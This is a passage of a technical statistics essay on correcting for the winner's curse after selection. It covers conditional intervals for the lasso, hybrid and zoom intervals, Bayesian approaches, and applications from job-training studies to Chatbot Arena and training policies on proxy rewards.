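Small leads are common when candidates are similar. With 100 tied candidates, the winner leads by less than 0.2 in about 40% of datasets. The lower end of the median conditional interval is about 14 standard errors below the winner's estimate, compared with 3.48 for a Bonferroni interval. With a million tied candidates, the distances are about 26 for the conditional interval and 5.45 for Bonferroni. But if one of 100 candidates has a true value of 7 and the other 99 have a true value of zero, the winner usually leads by more than 4 and the conditional interval is almost the same as the ordinary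 one. The Bonferroni interval is just as wide in this case as with 100 tied candidates.

### From the lasso to linear inequalities

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso*, showed that the same calculation works for a regression model chosen by the lasso. Let $y$ be the vector of responses and $u_j$ the vector of values of predictor $j$. The lasso picks the coefficients $b_j$ that minimize

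$$\tfrac12\Big\|y - \sum_j b_j u_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|.$$

The first term measures misfit, and the second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of a coefficient's absolute value. Many predictors don't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty, so their coefficients are exactly zero. The selected model $M$ contains the remaining predictors.

The solution satisfies simple optimality conditions. Let $e$ be the vector of residuals, $y$ minus the fitted values. For a selected predictor, the marginal gain in fit equals the marginal penalty, so $u_j^\top e$ is $\lambda$ if the coefficient is positive and $-\lambda$ if it is negative. For a predictor left out, $u_j^\top e$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, because the marginal gain in fit from including it would not exceed the marginal penalty.

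Now fix a model $M$ and a list $s$ of signs for its coefficients. Let $U_M$ be the matrix whose columns are the selected predictors. Solving the conditions for the selected predictors gives

$$\hat b_M = (U_M^\top U_M)^{-1}(U_M^\top y - \lambda s).$$

With $s$ fixed, this is a linear function of the data plus a constant, and so are the residuals. The lasso chooses this model with these signs exactly when two sets of requirements hold:

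- Each coefficient in $\hat b_M$ has the sign that $s$ gives it, which is one inequality per selected predictor.
- Each predictor left out has $u_j^\top e$ between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, which is two inequalities per predictor.

With ten predictors, four of them selected, there are $4 + 12 = 16$ inequalities, all linear in $y$. Stacked together they take the form

$$Ay \le b,$$

where $A$ and $b$ depend on the predictors, the penalty, the model and the signs, but not on the responses. The selection event is therefore a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The lasso divides the space of possible datasets into such regions, one for each combination of model and signs that it can produce.

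### The polyhedral lemma

The target is the same as in PoSI, the coefficient of predictor $j$ within the model $M$. Its least-squares estimate is a weighted sum of the responses, $\eta^\top y$, for some vector of weights $\eta$. If the noise terms are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$, one can split the data into the estimate and an independent remainder $r$:

$$y = c\,(\eta^\top y) + r, \qquad c = \frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|^2}.$$

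Substituting this into row $k$ of the inequalities gives

$$(Ac)_k\,\eta^\top y \le b_k - (Ar)_k.$$

If $(Ac)_k$ is positive, dividing by it gives an upper limit on the estimate. If it is negative, the inequality flips and gives a lower limit. If it is zero, the row doesn't restrict the estimate. The estimate must respect every limit at once, so only the tightest ones count:

$$V^- = \max_{k:\,(Ac)_k<0}\frac{b_k-(Ar)_k}{(Ac)_k}, \qquad V^+ = \min_{k:\,(Ac)_k>0}\frac{b_k-(Ar)_k}{(Ac)_k}.$$

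This is the polyhedral lemma. If we start at the observed data and change only this estimate, $V^-$ and $V^+$ are the values of the estimate at which we leave the region. Holding $r$ fixed makes these two limits fixed numbers. Because $r$ is independent of the estimate, the estimate then follows a normal distribution truncated to the range between them.

To get the interval, let $F_\beta(\eta^\top y)$ be the probability, under a true coefficient of $\beta$, that this truncated distribution gives a value no higher than the observed estimate. At the true coefficient, $F_\beta(\eta^\top y)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it falls between 0.025 and 0.975 in 95% of the datasets that lead to the same selection. The interval consists of all the $\beta$ for which $F_\beta(\eta^\top y)$ is in that range. Since $F_\beta(\eta^\top y)$ falls as $\beta$ rises, these values have no gaps,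 and a computer can find the two ends by searching for the $\beta$ at which it equals 0.975 and 0.025. Lee and colleagues also prove that intervals with conditional coverage keep the FCR at or below $\alpha$, however many coefficients the lasso selects.

Picking a maximum is a special case, with the inequalities $X_k - X_i \le 0$ for every rival $k$. For independent estimates, $V^-$ is the runner-up's estimate and there is no upper limit. The lemma also covers correlated estimates. Suppose two estimates have unit noise with correlation $\rho$. The part of $X_k$ that is independent of $X_i$ is $X_k - \rho X_i$, and the lower limit becomes

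$$V^- = \frac{X_k - \rho X_i}{1-\rho}.$$

With estimates of 3 and 2.8 and a correlation of 0.9, the limit is $0.1/0.1 = 1$, so the interval is 0.63 to 4.96 instead of −15.5 to 4.5. A lead of 0.2 is far more convincing when the two candidates share most of their noise, because shared noise cannot affect which one is ahead. Scoring policies on the same prompts can make them share noise in this way.

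Lee and colleagues applied the method to a diabetes dataset. With a penalty of about 190, the lasso selected four variables: body mass index, blood pressure and two variables labeled S3 and S5. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were almost identical to the ordinary ones, while PoSI intervals were 1.36 times as wide and intervals from splitting the data in half were about 1.41 times as wide. S3 was significant by its ordinary interval but not by any of the three corrected ones. They estimated the noise variance from a regression on all the predictors. This estimate doesn't exist when there are more predictors than observations, so an analyst may have to use a value known to be too high. Under some conditions, the resulting intervals are still valid but wider than necessary.

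### Infinite expected length

In this example the signals were strong. *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2018) proves that the interval has infinite expected length if the truncated distribution is bounded on at least one side.

The winner's interval shows why. When the lead $d$ is small, the interval is about $3.66/d$ standard errors long. The chance of a lead below some small $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, so averaging the length means integrating $1/d$ down to zero, which gives infinity. The true values affect how often the lead is small, but they cannot make the average finite.

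For the lasso, the expected length of the confidence interval depends on what the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on both the selected model and the signs of its coefficients always bounds the estimate's range on at least one side, so the expected length is always infinite. Conditioning on the model alone allows the estimate to fall in any of several ranges, one for each possible pattern of signs. The expected length is then infinite exactly when, for some dataset that leads to this model, the union of those ranges is bounded on at least one side. This never happens for a model with one predictor, and typically doesn't for a model with all the predictors. In simulated regressions with 100 observations, Kivaranovic and Leeb found that the expected length was usually infinite for models between these extremes. Whether it is infinite depends on the predictors and the selected model, not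 on the true coefficients or the noise.

The average interval length can be infinite even when most datasets give short intervals. With one candidate at 7 and the rest at zero, nearly every interval is about 3.9 standard errors long, but the average is still infinite. Kivaranovic and Leeb therefore also studied the quantiles of the length. The length that only a fraction $1-\kappa$ of intervals exceed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-\kappa)$, so making the fraction ten times smaller makes the length about ten times larger. With 100 tied candidates, half of the intervals are longer than about 16 standard errors, and one in a hundred is longer than 900.

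### Conditioning on less

One reply is that the method conditions on more than it needs to. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated, each estimate has a standard error of 1, and the lasso selects every predictor whose estimate is above 2 or below −2. For a predictor with an estimate of 2.1, the interval runs from −34.8 to 3.15 if we condition on its selection with a positive sign, but from −0.70 to 3.15 if we condition on its selection with either sign.

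The intervals differ because only the second uses the evidence against very negative coefficients. If the true coefficient were −30, the lasso would select the predictor with an estimate near −30, so an estimate of 2.1 would be extremely unlikely. Fixing the sign discards this evidence, because it restricts the comparison to datasets with positive estimates. By Kivaranovic and Leeb's bound, the second interval can never be longer than $3.92 + 4 = 7.92$, where 4 is the width of the gap between −2 and 2. However, it takes more computing time, because the analyst needs the limits for every sign pattern, and a model with 20 selected predictors has about a million patterns.

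Liu, Markovic and Tibshirani (2018), in *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso*, condition on even less. They distinguish between using the data to decide which variables to report and using the data to decide what a coefficient means. An analyst who commits in advance to the coefficients of the full model, which includes every predictor, does only the first. To report on variable $j$, the analyst then needs to condition only on the lasso having selected $j$, whatever else it selected.

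Liu and colleagues use the example of a study of 97 men with prostate cancer. The lasso selected seven of eight predictors, and three were highly significant in an ordinary analysis. The 90% intervals of Lee and colleagues included zero for two of those three and were very wide for the third. Conditioning on less gave much shorter intervals. If the coefficients are instead defined within the selected model, the analysis must condition on at least the whole model, and the intervals can still be too wide to use, especially with more predictors than observations. Liu and colleagues then let only the selected variables with strong effects determine what the coefficients mean, using a z-statistic of 2.49 as the threshold in the prostate example.

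Goeman and Solari (2024), in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*, the journal version of the paper that called the FCR paradoxical, point out that each of these intervals conditions on a different event, so there is no guarantee that the selected intervals as a group keep the FCR below $\alpha$. They give a numerical example where it exceeds $\alpha$. An analyst who reports several coefficients must correct again for all the predictors the lasso could have selected.

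### Softening the cutoff

The other response is to randomize the selection by adding artificial noise. Sifan Liu (2023), in *An Exact Sampler for Inference after Polyhedral Model Selection*, describes the effect as replacing a hard truncation with a soft one. An estimate just below the cutoff might still be selected, and one just above might not, so the probability of selection rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

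If the analyst had added unit noise to every estimate before choosing, and the runner-up's noisy score was 2.8, the 95% interval for the same winner, with an estimate of 3, would run from about −0.25 to 4.6, compared with −15.5 to 4.5 under the hard cutoff. The lower limit is higher because a candidate with a true value of −15 could have won with an estimate well below 2.8 and lucky noise, which would have been far more likely than an estimate of 3.

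For the lasso, the calculation involves an integral over several dimensions. Earlier methods usually approximated the integral by a random walk through the region, but the walk can explore the region so slowly that the result is unreliable. Liu gives a faster method that also estimates its numerical error, but it still requires a polyhedral selection event. Liu and colleagues raise a different objection to randomizing, which is that the selected variables change with the artificial noise and may not be the ones that would have been selected from the original data.

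### Which coverage to demand

Neufeld and colleagues argue that conditional intervals are worth having, even though unconditional coverage is much easier to get. In their simulation, 90% Bonferroni intervals were right in 98% of datasets but in only 81% of those where a wrong candidate won. When a wrong candidate wins, users of the Bonferroni intervals are "wrong twice": they adopt an inferior program and are also too confident about how well it works. Neufeld and colleagues add that conditional coverage leads naturally to a p-value for the selected candidate, whereas unconditional coverage doesn't because it averages over different selections.

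The percentages imply that a wrong candidate won in about 9% of datasets, or 90 out of 1,000, and that its interval missed the true value in 17 of those. In the other 910, the best candidate won and its interval was essentially always right. The 17 misses are well within the 100 that a 90% level allows, but they all occur when a wrong candidate wins, which is when a miss does the most harm.

A conditional interval would avoid most of those 17 misses, but often by being too wide to be of much use. When a candidate with a true value of zero beats a runner-up at 2.6, its lead is typically about 0.23, and the 90% conditional interval runs from roughly −10 to 4. The interval would be just as wide if the truly best candidate had won by 0.23, because the analyst cannot tell the two cases apart.

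Conditional coverage also requires the same coverage rate for candidates that are very rarely selected as for those selected often. Suppose the best of 100 candidates has a true value of 10 and the rest have a true value of zero. A wrong candidate wins less than once in ten billion datasets. When it does, its noise is usually near 5, so its Bonferroni interval almost always misses its true value of zero. Bonferroni therefore fails to give conditional coverage here as well, although the failure is too rare to be seen in practice. Neufeld and colleagues concede that requiring conditional coverage can leave almost no power to detect anything, and that unconditional coverage may then be more realistic.

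Goeman and Solari think that unconditional error rates are good enough. They treat the choice of what to test and the test itself as one procedure. A conditional procedure also satisfies the unconditional error limit, so there is always an unconditional procedure that rejects everything the conditional one rejects and possibly more. They call this observation trivial, but it implies that the analyst gains nothing from narrowing the list and then discarding the information used to narrow it.

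One of their examples is testing whether a winner has any effect. The conditional test divides the smallest p-value by the second smallest and rejects if the ratio is at most 5%. (For one-sided tests of normal estimates, this is the truncated-normal formula with $\theta = 0$.) Suppose the two smallest of 100 p-values are 0.00001 and 0.00002. The ratio is 0.5, so the conditional test does not reject, although each p-value is strong evidence on its own. An unconditional test that corrects for picking the smallest of 100 p-values rejects whenever that p-value is below about 0.0005, so it easily rejects here.

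Goeman and Solari simulated 100 hypotheses, of which between 0 and 10 had real effects of three standard errors. As the number of real effects grew, the conditional test became less likely to detect the winner, because the winner was more likely to have a close runner-up. The unconditional test became more likely to detect it, and outperformed the conditional test in every scenario. The conditional test is better when all the other p-values are close to 1, because it then requires only a p-value just below 0.05 for the winner, while the unconditional test still requires 0.0005.

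Some statisticians defend conditioning on principle. Kuffner and Young, for example, argue that valid inference should not use the outcome of the selection. Goeman and Solari reply that this outcome usually summarizes evidence about the candidates, so they see no general reason to ignore it.

The complaint about being wrong twice concerns where the errors fall, so their results about detecting more effects do not answer it. The disagreement is about which datasets to average over. A manufacturer whose drug gets attention only if it wins has reason to ask how often intervals for that drug are right when it wins. A developer who will deploy whichever policy wins usually has no special interest in any one policy, so the share of all winners with wrong intervals seems more relevant. But if overestimating a bad policy is especially harmful, the developer should care about the 17 misses.

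### Rules that can be written down

Conditional inference needs the complete selection rule, unlike data splitting and simultaneous intervals, because the conditional distribution depends on what the rule would have selected in datasets that were not observed. The analyst must fix the rule in advance, follow it exactly, and describe the resulting event well enough to calculate with it. Neufeld and colleagues note that unrecorded exploration is unlikely to meet these requirements, and that working out the selection event by hand is slow and must be repeated for each new rule.

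Many standard algorithms have polyhedral selection events once the analyst conditions on suitable details. Liu lists the lasso and some of its relatives, forward stepwise regression, which adds one predictor at a time, and a common procedure for selecting significant p-values. But even a small change to the algorithm can change the selection event. The theory of Lee and colleagues takes the lasso penalty as fixed, whereas in the prostate example Liu and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, which tries several penalties and keeps the one that predicts best on parts of the same data. Strictly, the selection event should then also include the condition that cross-validation chooses the same penalty.

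Clustering is a harder case. In the blood-cell study, the conditional method conditioned on the entire sequence of cluster assignments made by k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning cells to clusters and recomputing the cluster centers. On cells of a single type, its p-values were reasonably close to what they should have been. However, Neufeld and colleagues could not use the same preprocessing as for the other methods, because the calculation allowed only k-means applied directly to the transformed data. The results were also surprisingly sensitive to the random starting point and to small changes in how they assembled the dataset.

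Best-of-N has a simple selection rule, but the truncated-normal calculation also needs the distribution of the errors in the proxy rewards. If those errors come from a reward model trained on a limited set of human judgements, the judgements are the random data. The selection event then consists of all sets of judgements that would have produced a reward model that ranks the winning response first. Describing this event requires knowing how the reward model depends on its training data.

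### A policy trained by gradient steps

Training a policy usually means adjusting its weights in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the proxy reward on a batch of responses. To use conditional inference on the final policy, the developer would need to know three things:

- The complete rule that turns data into weights, including the starting weights, the order of the batches, the random numbers used to sample responses, the step sizes and the criterion for stopping.
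- The set of all datasets that this rule would have turned into the same policy.
- The distribution of the policy's estimated value within that set, for every true value the interval might contain.

A careful developer can record the first. The method breaks down at the second, and the long calculation is only part of the reason. The lasso's outcome is a list of variables, and a whole region of datasets leads to the same list, so the estimate can still vary once the list is fixed. The outcome of training is a set of continuous weights, and requiring exactly the same weights constrains the data by equations instead of inequalities. For example, if ordinary least squares is fitted by gradient steps until the weights stop changing, the final weights are the least-squares coefficients. Fixing those weights also fixes the estimates, which leaves no information for an interval.

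Simulation doesn't solve this problem. In principle, a developer could generate many artificial datasets, retrain on each, and keep those that lead to the same choice, but for continuous weights, practically none would. Even if the developer used a coarser description of the outcome that recurred once in 1,000 runs, keeping 1,000 datasets would take about a million training runs. The developer would also have to repeat or reweight those runs for each possible true value.

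Conditional inference can still handle a simpler choice at the end of training. Suppose the developer saves 20 versions of the policy during training, has people judge each version's responses to the same fresh prompts, and keeps the version with the highest average. If those judgements played no part in the training, the 20 versions are a fixed list of candidates, however complicated the training was. The selection event is again a set of linear inequalities between averages, and the polyhedral lemma gives an approximate interval once the developer has estimated the correlations. But if neighboring versions are nearly equal and their errors are not highly correlated, the interval may be extremely wide.

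### Changing the rule midway

A wide interval gives the analyst a reason to change the rule. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, with independent noise, and the winner leads only narrowly. After seeing the results, the analyst decides that the nine closest rivals were never serious options and removes them. The cutoff drops to the eleventh-highest estimate, and the interval becomes much shorter but misses the true value more often than its stated error rate.

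To see how often, note that given the eleventh-highest estimate, the top ten behave like ten independent draws from the same truncated distribution. The new interval treats the winner as a single draw, when it is the largest of ten. If the developer does this every time, the coverage is

$$0.975^{10} - 0.025^{10} = 78\%,$$

which is exactly the coverage of an ordinary 95% interval for the best of ten tied candidates. Removing the rivals from the calculation has brought back the winner's curse that they caused.

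A training run offers many similar opportunities. A developer who notices that the proxy reward is rising suspiciously fast might lower the step size, switch to another reward model or go back to an earlier version. Each decision may be sensible, but the event that produced the final policy now includes the developer's reaction, so a calculation based on the original plan conditions on the wrong set of datasets. Correcting it requires knowing both what the developer did and what they would have done if the reward curve had looked different.

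Changes unrelated to the data are harmless. If a run ends early because the computing budget was cut, the developer can treat the shorter run as the rule. A planned reaction, such as halving the step size whenever the score falls by a stated amount, is also part of the rule, although it makes the event harder to describe. For unplanned reactions, Goeman and Solari point out that simultaneous methods let users put off some decisions until they have seen all the data. The developer with 100 candidates could have dropped any of them after seeing the results and kept the Bonferroni interval for the winner, as long as the correction still counted all 100.

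## Intervals built for a single winner

Andrews and colleagues combined the conditional interval, which can be extremely long when the top estimates are close, with the simultaneous interval, whose width doesn't depend on how close they are. Their hybrid interval is similar to the conditional one when there is a clear winner, and it is never much longer than the simultaneous one when the top estimates are close. Unlike the conditional interval, it guarantees only unconditional coverage.

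### The hybrid interval

The method splits the allowed error $\alpha$ between two steps. For a 95% interval, Andrews and colleagues suggest using $\beta = 0.5\%$ for the first step and the rest for the second.

1. Compute a simultaneous interval for the winner at the level $1-\beta$, which is $X_{\hat\imath} \pm c_\beta$ if the noise has a standard error of 1. With 100 independent candidates, $c_\beta$ is 4.06, compared with 3.47 for a 95% simultaneous interval.
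2. Suppose this interval contains the winner's true value $\theta$. The winner's estimate is then within $c_\beta$ of $\theta$, and it is also above the runner-up's estimate $l$. For any given $\theta$, it therefore follows a normal distribution around $\theta$, cut off below at the larger of $l$ and $\theta - c_\beta$, and above at $\theta + c_\beta$.
3. Keep every $\theta$ for which this distribution gives a value at least as high as the observed estimate with a probability between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma = (\alpha-\beta)/(2(1-\beta))$, or about 2.26%.

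Among datasets where the first interval is right, the final one contains the true value with probability $(1-\alpha)/(1-\beta)$, or 95.5%. The first interval is right with probability at least $1-\beta$, so

$$P(\theta_{\hat\imath} \in C_{\hat\imath}) \ge (1-\beta)\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta} = 1-\alpha.$$

The third step excludes all values of $\theta$ outside the first interval, because the observed estimate would be impossible under them. The hybrid interval therefore always lies inside the first one, which limits its length.

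The same calculation gives a corrected estimate, the value of $\theta$ at which the probability in the third step is one half. If the calculation conditions only on the win, this estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever candidate won. The hybrid version is too high with a probability between 49.75% and 50.25%, and it always lies within the first interval.

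The table uses the winning estimate of 3 from the previous section, but now with 100 independent candidates. The 95% simultaneous interval is −0.47 to 6.47 in every row.

| Runner-up's estimate | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval | Hybrid estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 to 4.96 | 0.57 to 5.00 | 2.97 |
| 2 | −0.93 to 4.93 | −0.73 to 4.98 | 2.69 |
| 2.5 | −4.5 to 4.8 | −1.02 to 4.86 | 1.93 |
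| 2.8 | −15.5 to 4.5 | −1.05 to 4.52 | −0.20 |
| 2.9 | −33.9 to 4.0 | −1.05 to 4.12 | −0.89 |

The hybrid interval is shorter than the simultaneous one in every row, but in the last four rows both of its ends are lower. Because of the lower end, someone deciding whether to adopt the winner in a close race would do better with the simultaneous interval, as long as they committed to it before seeing the data.

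In a 2021 version of their paper, Andrews and colleagues simulated estimates of 50 policies, each with independent noise and a standard error of 1. They made 49 policies equally good and varied the lead of the other. When all 50 are tied, the ordinary 95% interval covers the winner's true value only 28% of the time. The simultaneous interval extends 3.28 standard errors in each direction whatever the true values are. The conditional interval's median length is more than twice that of the simultaneous interval in a tie, but shorter once the best policy leads by more than four standard errors. The hybrid interval had a shorter median length than the simultaneous one at every gap they tried. With a clear winner, it extends at most about 2.00 standard errors in each direction, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval.

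Like simultaneous intervals, hybrid intervals lack conditional coverage. In a simulation with two policies, the hybrid intervals' coverage among datasets where the worse policy won approached zero as the gap between the policies grew.

### Job training, neighborhoods and donations

JOBSTART's San Jose site was far enough ahead that the conditional and hybrid intervals were within about 4% of the ordinary interval's length, while the simultaneous interval was 47% longer than the ordinary one.

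Andrews and colleagues also adapted the method to forecast the result of a follow-up study, assuming that the program works equally well there. Both the conditional and the hybrid forecast intervals contained only positive values, whereas the replication's estimate was −$1,135 across all 12 sites and −$1,556 at the four that had copied the San Jose program most closely. The simultaneous interval overlapped the ordinary interval for those four sites but not the one for all 12, so the conclusion would have depended on which sites they compared.

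In the simulations based on JOBSTART, data splitting, which used only half the data to choose the site, lowered the average true effect of the chosen site by $514, or more than a quarter.

In their second application, the leading candidates' estimates were closer together. Researchers in Seattle had helped families with housing vouchers move to neighborhoods where children from low-income families go on to earn more as adults. The Seattle researchers chose roughly the top third of neighborhoods by estimated income in adulthood, so the estimates for the chosen neighborhoods were probably too high. Andrews and colleagues repeated this choice in the 50 largest US commuting zones and estimated how much better the chosen neighborhoods were than those where voucher families already lived. The table gives averages over the 50 zones, in percentile points of the income distribution.

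| Method | Estimated gain | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The gain survives the correction, but the ordinary intervals greatly understate the uncertainty.

The 2021 version includes an example in which the top two options nearly tied. A charity had tested 36 versions of a fundraising letter that promised to match donations, plus a control letter. The best version raised $1.52 per person contacted and the second best $1.51. The ordinary interval for the winner ran from $0.83 to $2.20. The conditional interval ran from −$47.66 to $1.42, even though donations cannot be negative. The hybrid interval ran from $0.19 to $1.47 and the simultaneous one from $0.40 to $2.63, so the simultaneous interval again had the higher lower bound. Even the corrected intervals are approximate, because the outcomes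 were far from normally distributed and each version had only about 20 donors.

### The zoom correction

The hybrid interval requires normal errors with known correlations. The zoom correction of Zrnic and Fithian can work without either assumption. It is a simultaneous method that allocates little of its allowed error to candidates that clearly have no realistic chance of being selected.

It starts from a test. Suppose the true values were some particular list $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$. Let $\Delta_j = \max_i \theta_i - \theta_j$ be the amount by which candidate $j$ falls short of the best. The test accepts the list if every estimate is close enough to its supposed true value:

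$$|X_j - \theta_j| \le \max\left(r, \frac{\Delta_j}{2}\right) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Clearly inferior candidates get a wide range because moderate errors in their estimates don't matter. If a candidate's estimate is too high by less than half its gap to the best candidate, it can win only if the best candidate's estimate is too low by more than half that gap. The active radius $r$ is the smallest number for which the test accepts the true list with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

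If the error distribution is known, a computer can find the active radius $r$ by simulation. It repeatedly draws a set of errors, sets to zero any error no larger than half the candidate's gap, and records the largest absolute error that remains. The $1-\alpha$ quantile of the recorded values is $r$. If all candidates are tied, no error is set to zero and $r$ is the usual simultaneous half-width. If one candidate is very far ahead, only its error counts and $r$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

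The winner's interval contains every value $t$ for which the test accepts at least one list with $\theta_{\hat\imath} = t$. The true list is among the accepted ones with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the interval has at least that coverage. Infinitely many lists assign the value $t$ to the winner, but Zrnic and Fithian prove that checking one of them is enough. In this worst-case list, the rivals have the true values

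$$\theta_j^t = \min\left(\tfrac23 X_j + \tfrac13 t,\; t\right).$$

This places each inferior rival as high as possible while keeping its estimate just inside its range. The gaps are then as small as the data allow, which makes $r$ as large as possible and $t$ as easy as possible to accept. The interval includes $t$ exactly when $|X_{\hat\imath} - t| \le r(\theta^t)$, which a computer can check over a fine grid of values.

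### A worked case

Suppose 100 policies have estimates, each with a standard error of 1. The winner's estimate is 15, the runner-up's is 14, and the other 98 are 0. We don't know how the errors depend on each other, so we have to add the probabilities of separate errors, as in a Bonferroni correction. Does a 95% interval for the winner's true value include 12.74?

In the worst-case list for $t = 12.74$, the runner-up's true value is also 12.74. The other 98 policies each have a true value of $12.74/3 = 4.25$, and half their gap to 12.74 is also 4.25. A normal error exceeds 4.25 in absolute value with probability about 0.00002, so the 98 together account for only 0.2 percentage points of the allowed 5%. The two leaders share the remaining 4.8 points, which gives an active radius of 2.26. The winner's estimate is exactly 2.26 above 12.74, so 12.74 is the lower end of the interval.

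At the upper end, the 98 trailing policies add almost nothing to the radius, which is 2.24. The zoom interval therefore runs from 12.74 to 17.24, while the Bonferroni interval for 100 candidates runs from 11.52 to 18.48. The zoom correction is almost the same as it would be for two policies, even though the search covered 100.

Locally simultaneous inference, an earlier method of Zrnic and Fithian, has the same aim. It uses a small part of the allowed error to rule out candidates that could not plausibly have won, then applies a simultaneous correction to those that remain. With a tenth of the error allotted to the first step, it rules out a candidate here only if its estimate is more than 16.2 below the winner's. None of the 98 is that far behind, so the interval is as wide as Bonferroni's. If they all trailed by 17, the method would rule them all out and the interval would extend 2.28 either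 way. The zoom correction has no such all-or-nothing threshold and does not require dividing the allowed error in advance.

### How large the gaps must be

Zrnic and Fithian simulated 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, with some tied for best and the rest all the same distance behind. They ran 100 trials per setting with 90% intervals. The zoom intervals were never wider than the locally simultaneous ones, and were much narrower at the smaller of the two distances tested. Hybrid intervals were about as good as the zoom intervals, but worse when there were many candidates, because their first step still corrects for all of them.

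The inferior candidates in this simulation trailed by a large distance, four or eight times the simultaneous half-width, which is about 13 or 26 standard errors for 100 independent candidates. The lower end of a 95% zoom interval with 100 candidates is the same as Bonferroni's unless at least one candidate trails the winner by more than $4 \times 3.48 = 13.9$ standard errors. In the earlier example where one candidate has a true value of 7 and the other 99 have zero, the lowest estimate is typically about 9.5 below the winner's. So the zoom interval extends 3.48 below the winner's estimate, whereas the hybrid interval extends about 2.00 below it.

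The zoom correction is most useful when the errors depend on each other in unknown ways, as on leaderboards where all models answer the same questions. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The zoom interval for the top model's score was narrower than both the Bonferroni and the locally simultaneous intervals. The method also gives a set of models that contains the truly best one with the stated probability. When models were scored by win rate, this set had six models, compared with nine under Bonferroni. When the score adjusted for the strength of each model's opponents, the set had one model instead of two.

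At Isaiah Andrews's suggestion, Zrnic and Fithian propose combining the two approaches by using a zoom interval as the first step of the hybrid method. They expect the result to beat the usual hybrid interval when the errors are normal with known correlations.

### When a prior does the correcting

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The data already determine which candidate won, so knowing the winner adds no information and the posterior needs no correction for selection. If the true values really follow the prior, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time, even among datasets where a particular candidate won. Andrews and colleagues accept this argument but point out that the coverage is an average over the prior. It can fall below 95% for a fixed set of true values or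 under a different prior. For example, the ordinary interval is a Bayesian interval for a flat prior, which treats all true values as equally plausible, but it contains the winner's true value less often than its stated rate.

After a large search, a mildly wrong prior can make the interval for the winner very unreliable. Suppose the analyst's prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and every true value is in fact zero. Each posterior mean is half the original estimate, and the 95% interval extends 1.39 on either side of it, so the interval misses zero whenever the original estimate is more than 2.77 from zero. This happens less than 1% of the time for one candidate chosen in advance, 24% of the time for the best of 100 independent candidates, and almost always for the best of 10,000.

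Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data, usually assuming that it is normal. In the neighborhood simulations, the true values were not normally distributed, and the coverage of 95% empirical Bayes intervals ranged from 1% to a little over 80% across commuting zones. These methods reduced the winner's curse but didn't remove it.

### Which error matters to the person choosing

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, argue that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. They distinguish three quantities:

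- The selective winner's curse, $X_{\hat\imath} - \theta_{\hat\imath}$, is the winner's curse discussed so far. It matters to someone forecasting how the chosen treatment will perform.
- The global winner's curse, $X_{\hat\imath} - \max_i\theta_i$, is how far the winner's estimate exceeds the best true value.
- Regret, $\max_i\theta_i - \theta_{\hat\imath}$, is the loss from not having chosen the truly best treatment.

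The selective curse equals the global curse plus the regret. In the earlier example with one candidate at 4 and 99 at zero, the winner's estimate averages 4.04 and its true value averages 3.66. The selective curse averages 0.38, of which 0.04 is global curse and 0.34 is regret. On average, the winner's estimate is close to the best candidate's true value but too high for the candidate that was picked. Because these two true values differ on average, no single corrected estimate can be unbiased for both.

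Berman and colleagues simulated trials of two treatments with 20 to 100 participants in total and normally distributed outcomes, repeating each setting 20,000 times. They varied the true difference between the treatments from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes. The methods they compared included data splitting, cross-fitting, several versions of the bootstrap, Bayesian shrinkage and the hybrid method. Cross-fitting chooses a winner on each half of the data, evaluates it on the other half, and averages the two results, even if the two halves chose different treatments.

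No method was best throughout:

- **Bias:** For the selective curse, cross-fitting did best up to differences of 0.5 standard deviations. For the global curse, it did best only in exact ties, and bootstrap corrections did best for small and moderate differences. At 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was best for both.
- **Squared error:** Bootstrap corrections and Bayesian shrinkage did well when the treatments were close, and the uncorrected estimate did well when they were far apart. Aggressive corrections could increase the squared error by overshooting or by making the estimate noisier.
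- **Coverage:** Splitting came close to 95% in ties. For moderate differences, Berman and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval and a new method of their own, and for large differences the ordinary interval.

Regret depends only on the choice, so using all the data to choose always gave the lowest regret. With 100 participants and a difference of half a standard deviation, the average regret was 0.003 standard deviations when all the data were used to choose and 0.019 when half were.

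The new method uses empirical likelihood, which builds intervals by reweighting the observations, without assuming a particular distribution. It first checks whether the leading treatments are close enough to count as tied, then adjusts the interval's cutoff based on the result. In the simulations its coverage was near 95%, including for yes-or-no outcomes, where the hybrid interval fell short in small samples. However, the proved guarantee is for the best true value, which may not be the true value of the observed winner. The guarantee is also only pointwise, meaning that coverage approaches 95% as the data grow for any fixed difference between the treatments, but may still fall short for some differences at a given sample size. Andrews and colleagues advise caution with such corrections, and prove that their own approximation holds uniformly over many possible distributions, including those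 with near-ties.

Berman and colleagues also ran simulations modeled on a commercial platform for testing web pages, with 5,700 visitors and between two and ten versions, 82% of which had no real effect. The results were broadly similar, but Bayesian shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number of versions grew. An optimizer typically compares far more than ten versions.

### Long lists and near-winners

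All these methods need a list of candidates and an estimate for each. The hybrid method also needs approximately normal errors and good estimates of their correlations. The theory behind its approximation assumes that the number of candidates stays fixed as the data grow, so it doesn't cover searches with many candidates relative to the amount of data.

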